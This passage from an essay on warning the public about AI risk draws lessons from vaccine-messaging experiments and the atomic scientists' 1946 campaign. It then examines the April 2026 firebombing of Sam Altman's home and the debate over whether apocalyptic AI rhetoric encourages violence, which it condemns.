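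Experiments provide better evidence about cause. Kreps and Kriner (2020) showed Americans different versions of scientific projections about Covid and found that playing down uncertainty could increase support for a projection at first, but that learning of a later reversal could remove this benefit or reduce trust in science. Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

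Honesty therefore reduced the number of people who wanted the vaccine in the vaccine study. An AI campaigner who admits that experts disagree should expect to lose some listeners too. But the campaigner may need those who remain to believe another warning next year, and one exposed exaggeration can cancel the gains from several campaigns, as the earlier calculation of exposure risk illustrates. An official who has told people that AI is safe faces the same problem, and will need their trust most when the reassurance turns out to be false.

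### The atomic scientists' campaign

People can also believe a warning completely and respond in a way that alarms the speaker. Late in 1945, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb began a campaign to put it under international control. They thought other countries would soon have bombs, that no defence would work, and that an arms race would end in a war that destroyed cities within hours.

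The atomic scientists openly set out to frighten people. In January 1946, Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb, published an article in *Collier's* magazine titled "I'm a Frightened Man". It began, "I write this to frighten you." Two months later, in the bestselling essay collection *One World or None*, the physicist Philip Morrison described New York suffering the destruction he had seen in Hiroshima. Albert Einstein chaired a committee to raise money for the cause, and the scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947.

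The campaign's one clear success came in August 1946, when Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission, as the scientists wanted, though the same law imposed strict secrecy. International control failed. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once that system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

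The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists had helped produce what they feared. They taught Americans to be terrified of atomic attack, and once international control had failed, that terror made it easier to win support for American nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. Urey, for example, said publicly in January 1950 that he was "very unhappy to conclude" that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb. He still feared nuclear war, but he now thought it would be worse if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

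The historian Jessica Wang, in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), instead blames loyalty investigations and anticommunism for weakening the scientists' movement. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against nuclear weapons, thinks those campaigns did much to restrain governments over the following decades. On this view, fear of the bomb made leaders more reluctant to use it and helped bring about later treaties, even though it could not prevent the arms race.

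The timing also counts against the idea that the campaign started the arms race. Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and more than four months before Urey's article. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that any American offer would have stopped him. In polls in the autumn of 1945, most Americans already wanted to keep the bomb secret. Soviet actions such as the blockade of Berlin in 1948 would have frightened Americans whatever the scientists had said.

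These objections don't refute Boyer's narrower claim that the campaign made the public readier to accept an arms race. The claim is very hard to test, because we can't observe what Americans would have accepted in 1950 had they never read the campaign's warnings in *Collier's*. But it is still plausible, because the campaign offered only one remedy, which depended on Moscow. When that remedy failed, people who were still afraid could turn to their own government's remedy of building more and bigger bombs.

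Campaigners who want a worldwide halt to AI face a similar danger. If they persuade Americans that superintelligence is a terrible weapon and then fail to get an agreement with China, frightened voters may decide that America must build it first. Campaigners could reduce that risk by explaining why winning the race would not make anyone safe and by asking for measures that would help even without an agreement.

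### Warnings as a reason to build AI

Some people think AI warnings have already backfired in this way, by inspiring people to found the companies now racing to build the technology. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

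Records from the time partly support him. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their early backer Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk, Altman and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2021 people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, founded Anthropic.

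Altman's email is better evidence than his tweet. He wrote the email before OpenAI existed, while the tweet praised an opponent for helping to achieve what that opponent most wanted to prevent, and may have been partly a joke. But the email was to Musk, a possible funder who was known to fear AI, so Altman had reason to give the explanation that would appeal to him, whatever his other motives were.

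Even if fear led the founders to start these companies, others might have built similar systems almost as soon. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began hiring the field's researchers. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. OpenAI probably sped things up by scaling that design aggressively and then releasing ChatGPT, which forced its rivals to hurry. A reasonable guess is that the warnings brought powerful AI forward by a few months to several years, and nobody has a good way to narrow that range. The warnings may also have led these companies to do more safety research than other founders would have done.

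The closest precedent predates the atomic scientists' public campaign. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close to having one, but after the letter the American government began looking into a bomb of its own. It moved slowly until a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

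Roosevelt and the founders of OpenAI could act on a warning by building the dangerous technology themselves, which an ordinary voter can't do. These cases are therefore a reason to be careful when warning investors, generals and engineers, particularly when claiming that somebody is bound to build the technology. They give much less reason to keep the danger from the public.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

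Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outer gate but injuring nobody. Prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that within an hour he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026).

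AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) describes court filings alleging that the suspect wrote of AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". The FBI says he carried a document in which he discussed killing Altman and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reports that, according to the authorities, he wrote in the document that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he had called AI development "a race to the grave" online.

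He had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI, as Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. This referred to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. If the allegations are true, he feared what the AI warnings describe, but got at least part of his idea of how to respond from a killing unrelated to AI.

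On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry between 19 years and life in prison. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and using explosives to damage property. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says that he was having a mental health crisis and did not want to hurt anyone, and that prosecutors have overcharged him. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that in June police were trying to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

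On 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of standing trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

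### How campaign groups responded

Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that works on the dangers of AI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the institute's statement that day. Two protest groups had to explain their contact with the suspect. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He never held a role in the group or attended its events.

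Stop AI, a smaller group that favours civil disobedience, said that he had asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after the group told him it would. A more serious case involved Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI told staff to shelter in place in November 2025 after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of the group in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. *You can't trust violence*, an online essay, describes its writer's calls to AI companies to warn their security teams about Kirchner.

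PauseAI argues that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements some would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This fits the research on efficacy, but one would also expect these groups to say it. The suspect spent two years on PauseAI's server, and neither the moderators' warning nor the group's petitions and protests prevented what he allegedly did. But nobody hears about the people whom a march or a friendly organiser did dissuade.

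### Whether apocalyptic language leads to violence

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts, because the ordinary rules no longer seem to apply. She finds this pattern in the Islamic State, in white supremacists who try to hasten the collapse of society, and in Ted Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly twenty years. Among people afraid of AI, she points to Moreno-Gama and to the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams still wants companies to be open about the risks, but thinks the discussion should rest "on facts and not fear".

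To show how common apocalyptic belief is, Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, but this figure also weakens her argument. It represents about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone, so something other than apocalyptic belief must separate the violent few from the rest. For the Islamic State and the white supremacist groups, an obvious candidate is a doctrine that members should kill, whereas the main groups that warn about AI tell their members not to.

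Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups critically, thinks telling people not to be violent isn't enough. She told Goldman that young and anxious followers who are looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody calls for violence. The investor Garry Tan goes much further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology and describing the suspect as a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies.

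Weiss-Blatt's claim could well be true of a few people, but one attack can't establish it. As Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, nobody knows how much the warnings changed the suspect and how much he was already troubled and sought out people who shared his fears. The order of events can rule out some explanations, such as Altman's suggestion that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker, published the week of the attack, might have played a part. The suspect had already written in December that it was "time to actually act", and by Maxwell's account he had checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, four days before the attack.

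Attacks connected with AI also have other causes. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note that read "no data centers". The note didn't mention extinction, so a campaign that leads with local or economic harms may also attract violent people. Mowshowitz adds that threats against public figures have increased across American politics, which AI can't explain. Researchers would need to compare many cases to show that warnings about extinction raise the risk of violence. For example, they could check whether threats against AI companies rise after such warnings get heavy coverage, and whether the people making the threats mention the warnings.

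Even if the warnings make violence slightly more likely, it does not follow that people should stop giving them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can itself breed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that raise those concerns. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a danger is no less real because somebody could use it to argue for violence. If AI could kill everyone, the public needs to know, even if a few people might react violently.

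Yudkowsky also tells people who share his fears that violence wouldn't work. He argues that an executive who quit or died would be replaced, that if a company closed, others would buy its chips, and that only a ban enforced by governments everywhere could work. Nate Soares likewise says that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work any better if the parent is certain of the diagnosis.

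The argument that such violence would not work is sound as far as it goes, but it might not persuade someone who believed that even a month's delay was worth a life, or someone experiencing psychosis. Mowshowitz is right to add that the violence would be wrong even if it worked. Campaigners who say only that it is ineffective give no moral reason against it to people who think it would work.

As a practical compromise, Mowshowitz also proposes that campaigners stop calling AI developers evil or "mass murderers", and stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves, even if the speaker thinks these things are accurate. But anyone who believes that everyone will die if superintelligence is built should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect and does not accuse a particular person. An honest speaker gives up very little by doing this, since they can still tell listeners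 everything they believe about the danger without an insult that might make some of them see an engineer as a target.

Executives have asked for more restraint than this. Altman wrote after the attack that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric", and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the public discussion was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting they should not voice their concerns, though he softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks. Articles in Platformer and Gizmodo noted that heads of AI companies had been giving frightening warnings for years. Altman had told a Senate hearing that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and in his blog post after the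 attack he called fear and anxiety about AI "justified". If campaigners stopped speaking, a frightened young man could still read that from the head of OpenAI, but fewer people would be telling him what he could lawfully do about it.
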